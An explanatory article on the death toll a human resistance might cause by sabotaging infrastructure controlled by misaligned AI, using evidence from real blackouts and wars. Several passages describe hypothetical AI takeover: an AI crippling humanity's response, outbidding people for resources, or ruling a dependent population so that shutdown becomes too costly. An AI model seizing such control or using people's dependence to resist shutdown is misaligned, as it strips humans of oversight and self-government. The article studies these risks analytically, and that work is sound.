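# The human cost of sabotaging AI-run infrastructure that people depend on

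## Why would disabling AI-run systems hurt the people who do it?

Researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) use the term loss of control for a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems by ordinary means. They worry mostly about misaligned AI, which pursues aims its makers and users did not intend and would not accept. If such a system ran a country's power, water, transport, communications and supply chains, people might try to fight it by disabling that infrastructure. Doing so would also shut down the pumps that bring their water and the refrigeration that preserves their food and medicine. A resistance's self-inflicted harm is the death and hardship it causes in this way among its own population. Most of the evidence about the likely scale of this harm comes from blackouts and wars that did not involve AI.

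This hypothetical scenario assumes that misaligned AI already controls the infrastructure, that most people are still alive, and that some of them can still act. Nothing like this has happened, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns that many such scenarios depend on capabilities nobody has demonstrated or on social conditions that may never arise. AI already helps run infrastructure across many sectors, according to *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, but this is far from controlling a power grid against its operators' will. Policy researchers have still begun to rehearse for something similar. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation, in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and had to recommend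 a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "strict" loss of control for outcomes as severe and permanent as human extinction, after which nobody remains to resist. It calls an event "bounded" if it does great damage but people can still contain it, with difficulty and "potentially at great cost". If people can still resist, the event is bounded, and the harm they do to themselves by resisting is part of the harm of containing it.

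### Shared dependence

Suppose one electrical substation supplies both a hospital and a nearby data centre that runs an AI system. Switching off the substation to disable the AI would also cut the supply to the hospital, whose patients had no part in the dispute.

On the night of 20 March 2025, an accidental transformer fire at the North Hyde substation in west London cut power to 71,655 homes and businesses. That count comes from the official inquiry, the *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025), by the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which balances electricity supply and demand in Great Britain. The outage also affected Hillingdon Hospital, roads and railways, and closed Heathrow Airport for most of the following day. Three data centres lost their supply too, but NESO found that they kept operating on backup generators. Anyone who had cut that supply to stop the computers would therefore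 have closed an airport and cut power to tens of thousands of homes without stopping the computers. NESO also found that the companies running the electricity networks do not generally know which of their customers count as critical national infrastructure, so even those companies could not have fully listed who would be harmed.

The harm can also spread beyond the power grid through a cascading failure, in which one system's failure spreads to others that depend on it, as from electricity to water pumping. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the usual route, in which electricity supports communications, communications support logistics and emergency services, and logistics supply food and health care. Some of these dependencies are circular. When communications fail, repair crews are harder to direct, so communications stay down for longer. Spare capacity and alternative suppliers can stop a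 cascade early, and the mathematical models in which coupled networks collapse together do not establish that real ones would. *Expert Assessment* adds that AI may connect systems that used to be separate, so that a local disruption could spread in ways nobody had predicted. If so, cascades in AI-run infrastructure may be worse than today's blackouts suggest. But the paper offers only an expert judgement about the direction of this effect, with no measure of its size.

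Researchers usually measure the human cost of such events in excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected for that place and time without the event. This count includes people a blackout killed indirectly. The closest historical parallel to the resistance's choice is scorched earth, the practice of destroying food, transport or industry on one's own territory so that an enemy cannot use them.

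### The history of the argument

The idea that people could not survive the loss of their machines is older than the computer. In Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller visits a country that destroyed its advanced machinery about five hundred years before he arrives. The book grew in part from "Darwin among the Machines", an article Butler published in June 1863 in the Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. The traveller translates the treatise that led to the destruction. Its writer fears that machines will come to rule over people and wants to stop them while it is still possible. But he concedes that the human race would be extinct in six weeks if people lost every machine at once, including every knife and piece of clothing, along with all machine-made food and all knowledge of how to build replacements. He therefore proposes to destroy only the machines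 that people can do without.

The six-week figure is satirical, and it rests on absurdly strict conditions, since no resistance would give up even its own knives. The passage is useful because it distinguishes the machines a society can spare from those it needs, which is what the Erewhonians fight over. They eventually condemn every machine that came into use in the previous 271 years, a cutoff they reach by haggling. Even this partial purge causes widespread misery. The "anti-machinists" win the civil war against the "machinists" by using every modern weapon they can get, and the war is said to halve the population.

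The best-known modern version comes from Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who taught at the University of California at Berkeley and later became a terrorist. According to the FBI's *The Unabomber* (2008), his bombs killed three people and injured 24 over 17 years. Investigators identified him only after two newspapers printed his 35,000-word essay against industrial society in 1995 and his brother came forward. He pleaded guilty in 1998. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted a long passage from the essay in his Wired magazine article *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He had found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which doesn't name Kaczynski as its author until the next page.

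The passage describes people gradually letting machines make more decisions because the machines' decisions bring better results, while society grows too complex for any human to make the decisions that keep it running. The machines end up in effective control, although they never seized power and nobody chose to hand it over. People cannot switch them off because they are "so dependent on them that turning them off would amount to suicide". Joy, whose friend David Gelernter had been gravely injured by one of Kaczynski's bombs, called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage and felt he had to confront it. Kaczynski concluded that industrial society should be brought down anyway, whatever followed. Nothing in the passage supports that conclusion, and if anything it is an argument against it.

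Calling it "suicide" to turn off the machines assumes both that people need what the machines supply and that nobody could supply it without them. A town may depend entirely on pumped water and still have engineers who can work the pumps by hand. Turning off the software there would be a serious nuisance, but it wouldn't be fatal.

Research on AI risk has since restated the argument several times. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that livelihoods come to depend on automated processes, people lose the skills to take over again, and shutting the processes down becomes increasingly harmful. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that states have a legal obligation to regulate AI, warns that shutting down an AI built into power grids, communications and finance might disrupt civilisation. It also quotes a bill that would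 have required developers to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when carrying out a full shutdown.

Sienicki and Sienicki gave the most careful recent version of this argument in October 2026. They argue that switching a system off is a good safeguard as long as people can spot the danger in time, confine it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. Dependence undermines the last condition. An organisation may keep the legal authority and physical access to shut a system down but be unable to use either because it has no workable alternative. Sienicki and Sienicki do not treat this as inevitable. They list dependence on the system and the availability of an independent fallback as separate factors in whether people can intervene, so a society could be high on both. This improves on Kaczynski's "suicide", which allows for no fallback.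 But they attach no numbers to these factors, so a resistance could not use the list to work out whether it would be risking hundreds of lives or hundreds of millions.

### What sets the size of the cost

How much the resistance would be hurt depends mostly on how much it disables, how long the systems stay down, and whether help can still come from outside.

The North Hyde outage was mild. The fire disabled one substation, and NESO found that the effect on the wider transmission system was limited. By 12:24 the next day, power was back for all but two of the 66,919 customers the local network company supplied directly. The city still had electricity, telephones and fuel for firefighters and engineers to use.

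The extent of a disruption depends partly on how many people lose service, but Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a small disruption to a critical service can matter more than a large failure in an isolated one. Harm also doesn't simply rise in proportion to duration. A million people without power for a hundred days and a hundred million people without it for one day are the same number of person-days, but there is little reason to expect the same number of deaths. Most households and hospitals have some supplies for the first day, but these will have run out by the hundredth unless somebody has brought more.

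The resistance faces a trade-off between stopping an AI and keeping outside help available. An AI that runs as many copies in many places may survive the loss of any one site, so local sabotage may achieve very little, though it leaves neighbouring areas able to help. Disabling systems across whole continents might achieve more, but it would leave every region needing help at once, with few able to give it. Equipment and expertise might survive without doing much good because, as Sienicki and Sienicki observe, a society can have both and still lose the ability to get them to where people need them.

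### Three kinds of opponent

Counts of excess deaths normally compare a disaster with ordinary times in the same place. That baseline is right for measuring what a blackout did, but a resistance deciding whether to cause one would need to compare it with what the AI would do if left alone, and the result would depend on which AI it faced.

In some scenarios, an AI intends to kill people, perhaps only because they stand in the way of its aims. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a system that first cripples humanity's ability to respond and then slowly rebuilds infrastructure under its own control. If nobody stops such an AI, the population will die anyway, and the services it provides will only keep people alive a little longer. Almost any harm from sabotage, short of extinction, could then be smaller than the harm from doing nothing, provided the sabotage works. If it fails, it will only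 have brought some of the deaths forward. However, an AI that controlled the water and power and wanted people dead could stop supplying them. If it keeps supplying them, it may still need people for something, it may be waiting for a better time to act, or it may not intend to kill them.

The AI might be indifferent to people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes an economy so geared to AI activity that it no longer maintains the infrastructure and supply chains people need to survive, while AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Joy had already quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected competition among robotic industries to drive the price of necessities beyond human reach. In this scenario the services fail slowly even if nobody attacks them, and sabotage makes the loss sudden. Early on, sabotage would destroy services that still keep most people alive,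 while later there would be less to lose but perhaps fewer people left who could rebuild. An indifferent AI might also stop working by itself, so a population that relies wholly on AI is at risk even without sabotage. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a fully automated world in which this happens and people have to rebuild with their own labour, possibly from a primitive level of technology and amid violent conflict. In that analysis, whether humanity would survive depends on the state of the world at the time.

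The hardest case for a resistance is an AI that rules people and keeps them alive. Sienicki and Sienicki treat permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses any meaningful influence over its future, as a catastrophe distinct from extinction, and they note that it could go together with survival and even material prosperity. People would still have electricity, and their hospitals may be better than before. Anyone killed by sabotage would then otherwise have lived longer, and the resistance would be seeking self-government, whose value can't be measured in lives. The justification also depends heavily on the disempowerment being permanent. If people could realistically regain control by other means, killing part of the population to regain it sooner would be much harder to defend.

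A resistance might not know which kind of AI it was facing. Kaczynski is confident that people would depend on machines, but he declines to guess how machines in charge would behave. An AI that intended to kill people later could look for years like one that meant to look after them, and the resistance would suffer the harm from its own sabotage before anyone found out which it was.

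## How does losing electricity lead to deaths?

Blackouts kill people mainly by stopping the services that run on electricity, some of which fail much later than others. The German parliament's Office of Technology Assessment (TAB) published the main study of how services fail in a long blackout in 2011. Its scenario was an outage of about six weeks across several German states, according to *Consequences of a power outage on critical infrastructures* by the consultancy EBP, which contributed an expert report. TAB's main finding, announced in *A large-scale and prolonged power blackout* (2011), was that after only a few days nobody could guarantee essential goods and services to the people affected.

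The study relies on expert interviews and step-by-step reasoning because its budget did not cover modelling, according to the researcher Florian Jehn, who summarises it in English in *The consequences of large scale blackouts*. Two more recent documents help bring it up to date. *Stromausfall* (2026), by Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection (BABS), works through a scenario in which August storms cut off power to 2.5 million people for about two days, and to some places for up to four. *Bericht zur Nachbereitung der Krisenbewältigung durch das Bezirksamt nach dem Anschlag* (2026), by the Steglitz-Zehlendorf district office (Bezirksamt), reviews the office's response to a real act of sabotage that cut power to more than 100,000 Berlin residents in January 2026, most of them for four days.

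### The first hours

Electrical equipment without a battery or generator stops at once. Trains and lifts halt with people inside, and traffic lights go out. BABS expects fatal road accidents to cluster on the first day and become rarer from the second, when most people have stopped commuting. Cash machines and tills fail, so people can pay only with the cash they have, and only in shops that stay open. Petrol stations can't pump the fuel in their tanks. Most heating stops too, because gas boilers and heat pumps both need electricity, according to the UK government's advice page *Power cuts*.

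BABS estimates that mobile networks would last about half an hour and landlines about four hours. Emergency call centres would be overloaded within minutes, partly by calls from people stuck in lifts and automatic alarms from security systems whose batteries are running down. Anyone who had a heart attack that evening might be unable to call an ambulance.

The sources disagree most about water. According to Jehn, TAB expected most water systems to fail almost immediately, leaving people with only what remained in the pipes and what gravity could deliver, and those on higher ground with nothing. In the Swiss scenario, about 700,000 of the 2.5 million people lose their drinking water for two days. Water and sewage services continued normally in Berlin, where the waterworks had backup power and the water company brought mobile generators to some of its sewage pumping stations. Tap water can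 therefore keep running during a blackout if the water company has prepared for one and can keep its generators fuelled.

TAB seems too optimistic in expecting airports to keep running for days or even weeks on their own emergency power. The much smaller North Hyde outage closed Heathrow for most of a day, and BABS assumes that airports in the affected area would shut down in an orderly way.

### The first three days

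A closed refrigerator keeps food cold for about four hours and a full freezer for about 48, according to *Be Prepared for Power Outages*, a county government's advice page. After that, people have to eat what is thawing or throw it away, and BABS expects some to get food poisoning. Many households can't cook. Private driving falls sharply after the first 24 hours as cars run out of fuel, so shop workers, nurses and carers start to have trouble getting to work.

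In a power cut, health care fails first outside hospitals. Doctors' surgeries and pharmacies in Berlin do not usually have backup power, and all of those in the outage area lost power. A pharmacist with full shelves may still be unable to look up a prescription or order more stock, because both need a working computer. Hospitals are better protected. The five Berlin hospitals had generators for their emergency departments and intensive care units, and within 48 hours the fire brigade and the federal disaster relief agency had supplied the hospitals with temporary power. No hospital had to move patients because of inadequate technical backup. Care homes waited longer for power, up to 72 hours. They have a duty to prepare for emergencies, but Bezirksamt Steglitz-Zehlendorf found that most had not done enough.

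The Berlin outage came during constant frost. About 12,000 homes lost their district heating because the pumps that circulate hot water from a central plant had no power. Homes cooled quickly, and 2,760 people in the area were over 85. The district office concluded that the length of the outage, the frost and the loss of communications did more to make the event so serious than the power cut itself.

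The Berlin outage also covered a small area, at most three kilometres from north to south, so anyone able to travel could reach a shop, pharmacy or doctor that still had electricity. The generators and the crews who installed them came from places that still had power too. A wide outage would remove these advantages.

### The first two weeks

TAB expected medical care to break down completely within about a week, even with extensive help from the surrounding region. Jehn concludes that most patients who need life-critical care would probably die after that point. BABS expects hospitals' backup power to be largely secure, but its scenario ends after four days. In that scenario, some generators at other organisations break down mechanically, and others run out of diesel because roads are congested, suppliers are hard to contact and everybody wants fuel at once.

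TAB found that shops in Germany could sell out of food within a few days, even though the country had large reserves, because most shops hold little stock and rely on frequent deliveries. Animals on intensive farms can die within hours or days once their ventilation, heating and feeding systems stop. Banks can protect their records and their payments to each other, but many branches would close within days and cash machines would not work, so people would run short of cash and find it harder and harder to buy the food that was left.

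Dmitry Ivanov simulated how blackouts affect deliveries in *Blackout and supply chains* (2022). His model has one factory, four distribution centres and 50 customers who reorder an everyday product every seven days, and it records the share of a year's orders that can be filled from stock. A blackout of five or ten days at the factory and all the distribution centres lowered that share by about 2%, roughly the equivalent of one missed weekly order. A 15-day blackout was equivalent to missing about two orders, or about four if customers panicked and bought much more than usual. These are averages over a year for a single product, so they don't measure how hungry people would be in the worst week.

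Typhoon Faxai caused an outage of about this length in Japan in September 2019. It cut power to about 934,000 households and water to about 140,000, according to Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Review on modeling the societal impact of infrastructure disruptions due to disasters*. Full restoration in Chiba Prefecture took around two weeks, during which more than half of the affected households could not do daily activities such as cooking, bathing and washing clothes. The rest of Japan still had electricity and could send help.

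### The rest of the month

TAB considered predictions beyond the first week mostly impossible, and planners elsewhere rarely attempt them. The most severe Swiss scenario is a complete winter outage of five to seven days, followed by weeks or months of gradual recovery. NESO's *Assurance Framework 2025–26* (2025) sets out a British standard, effective 31 December 2026, that requires the grid operator to be able to restore 60% of national demand within 24 hours and all of it within five days. A resistance that kept the power off for a month would far exceed what these plans cover.

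Past disasters are therefore the best guide to the later weeks. Hurricane Maria blacked out almost all of Puerto Rico in September 2017, and Yang and colleagues report that less than 20% of the island's electricity was back after a month. *The impact of Hurricane Maria on individuals living with non-communicable disease* is based on accounts from ten Puerto Rican communities, seven of which had no electricity for more than six months. A municipal employee in one community recalled that doctors' offices and pharmacies had closed because they could not operate without power. Eight of the ten communities reported that patients could not use ventilators or other medical equipment at home.

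Dirty water becomes more dangerous as the weeks pass. Sewers can block when less water flows through them, though Jehn thinks this would take some weeks to become a serious problem. Operators may have to release untreated sewage into rivers, which some people may by then be using for washing or drinking. During a fuel shortage in north-west Alaska, Iñupiaq villages lost their clean water because they had no heat or electricity to stop the pipes from freezing. Jessel, Sawyer and Hernández (2019) report in *Energy, Poverty, and Health in Climate Change* that infectious diseases, hygiene-related diseases and pneumonia increased there.

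Food supplies would also depend more and more on whether lorries and trains could run. An ice storm in southern China in 2008 disrupted power, railways and supply chains, and food became scarce and more expensive in 11 provinces. Harvests and fertiliser would matter more after the first month.

### Who dies first, and from what

People who need electricity to breathe are in danger within minutes of losing it. Oxygen concentrators, which extract oxygen from air, stop when the power does. *Reducing global inequities in medical oxygen access* reports that a doctor in Sierra Leone told the Lancet Global Health Commission on medical oxygen that patients had died waiting for a hospital generator to start, which sometimes took five minutes. People who use breathing machines at home may have no generator at all. *Health System Factors Affecting the Experience of Non-Invasive Ventilation Provision*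 found that some patients with neuromuscular disorders in New Zealand had received no backup battery and would have had to buy one, which one patient said would cost $700. Some could not take off their own masks and feared that they would suffocate if the power failed while they slept.

Dialysis patients have longer, usually days, but they need a clinic with both electricity and clean water. In Puerto Rico, the power cuts interrupted the water supply, which put dialysis at risk even at clinics that might have had generators. TAB expected dialysis centres to need at least partial evacuation within days, though it was unclear where the patients could go.

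Insulin should be refrigerated for long storage, but a vial in use generally keeps for about four weeks at moderate room temperature, and for less time in hot weather. Most people who use insulin would therefore be in danger only once their own supply ran out and no pharmacy could replace it. That would happen within days for some and after nearly a month for others.

Cold and heat kill older people in particular. After Hurricane Irma, researchers in Florida compared 27,892 nursing-home residents who had lost power with 26,203 who had not. Those who lost power had higher rates of illness and death, and the researchers suspected heat, according to an account in *Patients' views of the healthcare services during power outages in Pretoria*. The worst affected were aged 65 to 74. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* reports that the same age group was the most vulnerable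 in New York during the 2003 blackout, so the danger extends beyond the very old. Researchers suggested that climbing stairs, longer waits for ambulances and closed pharmacies may all have contributed to the New York deaths.

But power cuts in hot weather do not always lead to many more deaths. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage*, a study of the Tokyo area, found little effect on mortality and no sign that the outage made hot days deadlier. It suggests that the effects of blackouts differ so much because of the season, the time of day and the cause of the outage.

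Some people die from their attempts to cope without power. Using a portable generator, barbecue or stove indoors can kill a whole household, because these produce carbon monoxide, a gas with no smell or colour. BABS also expects candles to cause several fires. Warnings could prevent most of these deaths, but they have to reach people while phones and televisions are off.

Contaminated water is especially dangerous for infants, because diarrhoea dehydrates them faster than it does adults and many depend on formula mixed with water. The Alaskan evidence shows infections rose when clean water ran out, but it does not show how many infants would die in a large city.

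Illness also increases among people who do not rely on medical devices. *The association between power outages and cardiovascular and respiratory hospitalizations* examined older Americans covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme, in 2018. Even one-hour outages were associated with more hospital admissions for heart and lung problems, and longer outages with more still. The study found no minimum duration for this association. Counties where more people used electrical medical equipment had lower admission rates after outages, although the researchers had expected such users to fare worse. County averages can't show what happened to individual users, and admissions are a poor measure of deaths when an outage closes hospitals.

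### Why losing communications makes each danger worse

In Berlin, it took about 48 hours for mobile transmitters at the edge of the outage area to let people inside make emergency calls, and then only where the signal reached. Nobody knew how many people in the area were receiving care at home, although some depended on ventilators or dialysis. Home emergency buttons, which many older people use to call for help, would also stop working, and rescuers would then have to find patients by knocking on doors.

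Many of the deaths described above happen because help comes too late, or because people do not know something that would have saved them. Someone with a failing ventilator may live close to a building with a generator and never hear about it. After Hurricane Isaac struck Louisiana in 2012, hospitals treated what *Keeping the power on to home medical devices* calls "electricity emergencies", people who were ill only because their equipment had no power. Libraries and charity shelters eased some of the demand on hospitals by letting people plug in, but this works only if people know where to go. A person who needs insulin has to find the one pharmacy that is open, and parents have to learn that the water is unsafe before they give it to a baby.

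People also need to know how long the outage will last. The Berlin grid company first expected to restore power by late evening on the first day, and the district office learned only at about 15:30 that this would not happen. By then, a frail person who had decided to wait at home would have had little daylight left to leave. BABS expects officials to rely on battery radios, their own emergency radio network and messengers. These can carry general instructions, but they don't let a sick person at home call for help.

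If a resistance had shut down the communications systems itself, to stop an AI from using them, it would face the same problem on a larger scale. It would have no way to warn most people about the dangers.

### A city of a million people

Germany's emergency wells could supply each person with 15 litres of water a day, roughly a tenth of what people there normally use. Jehn thinks 15 litres should be enough for drinking, preparing food and basic hygiene. A city of a million people would normally use about 150 million litres a day and could survive on about 15 million. If the city had no wells, delivering that smaller amount would take 600 tanker loads a day, at 25,000 litres each.

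People in the same city eat about three million meals a day. Refrigerated food starts to spoil within hours and frozen food after about two days. Shops have only a few days' stock, even if they can open. Tins and dry food at home would last some households much longer than others.

Fuel is harder to state as a daily amount per person, because the need depends on how many generators, ambulances and delivery lorries the city must keep running. The amount in storage matters less than whether people can get to it. Cars and lorries start with the fuel in their tanks, and most petrol stations can't refill them during a power cut.

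The Swiss scenario gives a rough idea of how many people would be affected if power returned within two to four days. The last column divides the BABS estimates by 2.5. A real city might do better or worse, depending on its housing, backup systems and weather.

| Effect | BABS scenario, 2.5 million people | City of one million |
|---|---|---|
| No phone or internet for two days | 2,500,000 | 1,000,000 |
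| Food supply interrupted for two days | 900,000 | 360,000 |
| Drinking water affected for two days | 700,000 | 280,000 |
| In need of support for three days on average | 360,000 | 144,000 |
| No district heating for two days | 200,000 | 80,000 |
| Fuel supply disrupted for one day | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Deaths | 320 | 128 |

The death toll is a planner's estimate for a summer outage in a rich country that gets outside help. It can't be used to predict deaths over a month, because the people most at risk die early and new dangers appear later.

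In a city whose waterworks had no backup power, tap water would be the first of the three supplies to run out, within hours in the highest districts. Where the pumps do have generators, water could last as long as their fuel, and fresh food would run out first. Fuel would matter more in a longer outage. By the second week, tankers would need it to deliver water, lorries to restock the shops and hospitals to keep their generators running. It looks like a minor problem in the table because that outage is too short for most drivers to need to fill up.

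## How many people have died in real outages?

The 320 deaths in the Swiss scenario are a planner's estimate for a blackout that hasn't happened. After a real outage, officials usually use death certificates to count the deaths they can trace to it, such as a poisoning by generator fumes. That count misses a heart patient who died because the ambulance came an hour late. A count of excess deaths includes the heart patient, but ordinary deaths vary a lot from day to day, and in a short outage that variation can exceed the number of deaths the outage caused.

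### Ten hours without power

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity for about ten hours. Officials confirmed seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal. Four of the eight deaths came from fires or carbon monoxide after people improvised light, heat or power.

Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, looked for deaths that officials had missed. They fitted three statistical models to daily deaths from all causes between 2010 and 2024 in 22 regions with about 55 million people. They used the model that best reproduced past deaths to predict how many people would have died in the week of the blackout if the power had stayed on, allowing for temperature, public holidays and Covid-19.

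Deaths in Spain on the day of the outage were close to the number the model predicted. Over that day and the next two, 167 more people died than predicted. The 95% credible interval is 28 to 300, meaning that if the model is right, there is a 95% chance that the true number is in that range. Women aged 85 and over accounted for 98 of the 167 excess deaths. The paper gives the overall rise as 2.4%, but about 3,500 people normally die in Spain in three days, so 167 is nearer 5%.

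Over the full week, the estimate of excess deaths in Spain falls to 72, with an interval from −202 to 319, so the weekly figures don't show that the blackout caused a lasting rise in deaths. Konstantinoudis and Riou think some very frail people may have died a few days early, which would leave fewer deaths for the rest of the week. They also note that a longer window adds noise by including days when the blackout had little or no effect. The data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

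Portugal had an estimated six excess deaths over three days, with a range of −65 to 73, so there was no clear overall rise, although deaths among men under 65 rose by about 25. Konstantinoudis and Riou suggest that Portugal's more centralised care system for older people, or better backup power, may have helped. They couldn't test whether power returned sooner in places with fewer excess deaths, because nobody has published restoration times by region. Some customers in Andalusia were reconnected early, at about 17:00, but it was one of only two Spanish regions with signs of extra deaths on the day of the outage.

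García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) had earlier estimated a similar total for Spain but interpreted it much more cautiously. In *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, they used the country's routine monitoring system, which collects death notices from civil registries covering 94% of the population. They found 147 excess deaths over three days (95% confidence interval −35 to 330), with deaths about 7% above expectation on each of the two days after the blackout. But when they made the same three-day calculation for 162 days in the same season across six years, 11 other days had a higher excess, and none of those followed a national blackout. They therefore declined to say that the outage had caused the deaths.

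The two studies agree on the total and on the larger rise among women, but they disagree about age. García-García and colleagues found the biggest increase among people aged 65 to 84, while Konstantinoudis and Riou found it among people over 84. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both teams counted largely the same deaths. The later study's method is better because it tested its models against past data and reported the results, but the Spanish figure still depends on two days with high death counts.

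### One to four days

The effect on deaths was clearer in New York City's blackout of August 2003. According to the New York City Health Department's *How power outages affect health*, the power failed at about 4:10 pm on a day with temperatures above 90°F (32°C). Some neighbourhoods had it back by early the next morning, and the whole city by that evening. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* reports about 90 excess deaths, a rise of 28%. Konstantinoudis and Riou, citing the original research, report that accidental deaths more than doubled and other deaths rose by a quarter. Smaller blackouts in the city between 2002 and 2014 were followed by increases in deaths of 2% to 6% over one to three days.

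*Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* reports that the same research found the risk of dying in New York stayed high for the rest of the month after the blackout. If the blackout had only brought deaths forward by a few days, deaths should have fallen below normal soon afterwards. The paper is also the main study of Florida's nursing homes after Hurricane Irma. In homes that lost power, residents' mortality was about 25% higher in the first week and about 10% higher over 30 days. A rise in the first week alone would have averaged about 6% over the month, so there were probably some extra deaths in the later weeks too, although the estimates are uncertain enough that there may have been none.

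Typhoon Faxai cut the power in some Japanese districts and spared others nearby, which allowed a comparison closer to an experiment. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* compares 46 districts that lost power with 90 that did not, across seven prefectures around Tokyo (excluding Tokyo itself). Deaths in the affected districts rose by 11% over the first three days, with an interval of 2% to 22%, then returned to normal, with no clear dip over the next 18 days. The study found no sign that the outage had made the heat deadlier, so the extra deaths presumably had some other cause, and the typhoon itself may account for some of them.

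Even a careful official count can miss many deaths, as it did after the winter storm that hit Texas in February 2021. Svitek (2022) reported in the Texas Tribune that the state's final count was 246 deaths. Nearly two-thirds died of hypothermia, about 10% died because an existing illness got worse, and 8% died from carbon monoxide. The state took almost a year to settle on that total, partly because repair crews kept finding bodies in damaged homes.

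BuzzFeed News (2021) calculated excess deaths instead and published its data and code. It fitted a model to weekly deaths from 2015 to 2019, subtracted deaths from Covid-19, and found 702 excess deaths in the week ending 20 February, with a range of 426 to 978. The official count at that point was 151. BuzzFeed News ran the same model on five neighbouring states, which the storm also hit without causing such severe and prolonged outages. This comparison matters because cold weather kills people even when they have electricity, but it can't show how many Texans the cold alone would have killed. The method can also miss a hundred deaths in a state as large as Texas. When the journalists applied a similar method to Hurricane Harvey, which flooded the Houston area in 2017 and killed just over 100 people in the state, they found no clear excess.

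A week may also be too short a window. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* compared the 231 Texas nursing homes that reported losing power or water with the rest. The affected homes had higher mortality, and the difference appeared in the third to fifth weeks.

### Months without power

Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria, which struck on 20 September 2017, is the best-studied case of a long outage in a society that depended on electricity. Estimates of the death toll range from 64 to 4,645. The government first reported 64 deaths. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* (Cowan, Zavala and colleagues, 2025) explains that this was a severe undercount because the island had not adopted the federal procedure for certifying deaths that a disaster causes indirectly. A study the government later commissioned put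 the number at 2,975 over about six months.

That study, by Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg and colleagues (2018), in *Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria*, had to account for the many people who left the island after the storm, a problem that short outages don't have. A smaller population should have had fewer deaths, so the same number of death certificates implies a larger excess. The researchers estimated about 1,200 excess deaths using ordinary census trends, which ignored the departures, and about 3,000 after allowing for them. They preferred the higher estimate, so more than half of the accepted death toll depends on an estimate of how many people had left.

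Cowan and colleagues found the same effect in death certificates, which recorded 18,510 deaths from mid-September 2017 to the end of March 2018, 1,650 more than in the same months a year earlier. But the rate per 100,000 residents rose from 501 to 568, which comes to roughly 2,200 extra deaths in a population of about 3.3 million. Deaths per head rose by 43% for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), 23% for Alzheimer's disease, 18% for cardiovascular disease and 15% for diabetes, while cancer deaths hardly changed.

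The highest figure comes from *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*, a survey in which Kishore, Marqués and their co-authors asked 3,299 randomly chosen households who had died between the hurricane and the end of 2017. Scaled up to the island, the answers gave 4,645 excess deaths, with a confidence interval of 793 to 8,498. The interval is wide because few people die in 3,299 households over three months. The researchers thought the true figure was probably higher, since nobody was left to report the deaths of people who lived alone. They attributed a third of the deaths to delayed or interrupted medical care. The average household went 84 days without electricity, 68 without water and 41 without mobile phone service, according to Harvard University.

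Other estimates are much lower. Maryland Today mentions one of 1,139 deaths, and Rivera-Hernandez, Kim and colleagues (2022) say in *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure* that most scientific estimates fall near the bottom of a range from 910 to 4,645. But Cowan and colleagues cite a review that estimated 3,000 to 3,500 deaths after accounting for people who left. Estimates for the first six weeks are closer together. BuzzFeed News found 961 excess deaths and the New York Times found 1,052. We can therefore be confident that at least a thousand people died, and the total is likely near 3,000 if the emigration estimates are about right.

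None of these numbers is a count of deaths from the blackout alone. Maria also flooded homes and damaged roads, and the island's health system was in poor shape before the storm. According to GW Today's *Poor, Elderly Puerto Ricans Faced Risk of Dying in the Six Months*, Santos-Burgoa's team said that learning how the hurricane was involved in the 2,975 deaths would take further research, including interviews with families.

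### Destruction in war

The closest wartime parallel is Iraq in 1991. Coalition bombing that January and February disabled most of the country's electricity generation, and water pumping and sewage treatment failed with it. A few months later, Alberto Ascherio and colleagues surveyed 271 clusters of 25 to 30 households, chosen to represent the whole population. In *Effect of the Gulf War on infant and child mortality in Iraq* (1992), they reported that mortality among children under five had roughly tripled after the war began, and estimated more than 46,900 excess child deaths between January and August 1991.

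Beth Osborne Daponte, a demographer who had worked on Iraq at the US Census Bureau, tried to estimate all the deaths of that year by cause. *A Novel Method for Verifying War Mortality while Estimating Iraqi Deaths* reports her estimate of 49,000 to 63,000 military deaths. She attributed about 3,500 civilian deaths to the direct effects of the war and about 111,000 deaths to the poor health conditions that followed it. If her estimates are even roughly right, the loss of services killed far more civilians than the bombs did.

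The main difficulty with this evidence is that other events besides the bombing could have contributed to the deaths. The United Nations had imposed a near-total trade embargo in August 1990, and uprisings broke out across the country as soon as the fighting with the coalition ended. A child who died of diarrhoea in May 1991 might have lived if the water plant had been running, or if the country had been able to import medicine, and neither study could separate the effects of the bombing from those of the embargo.

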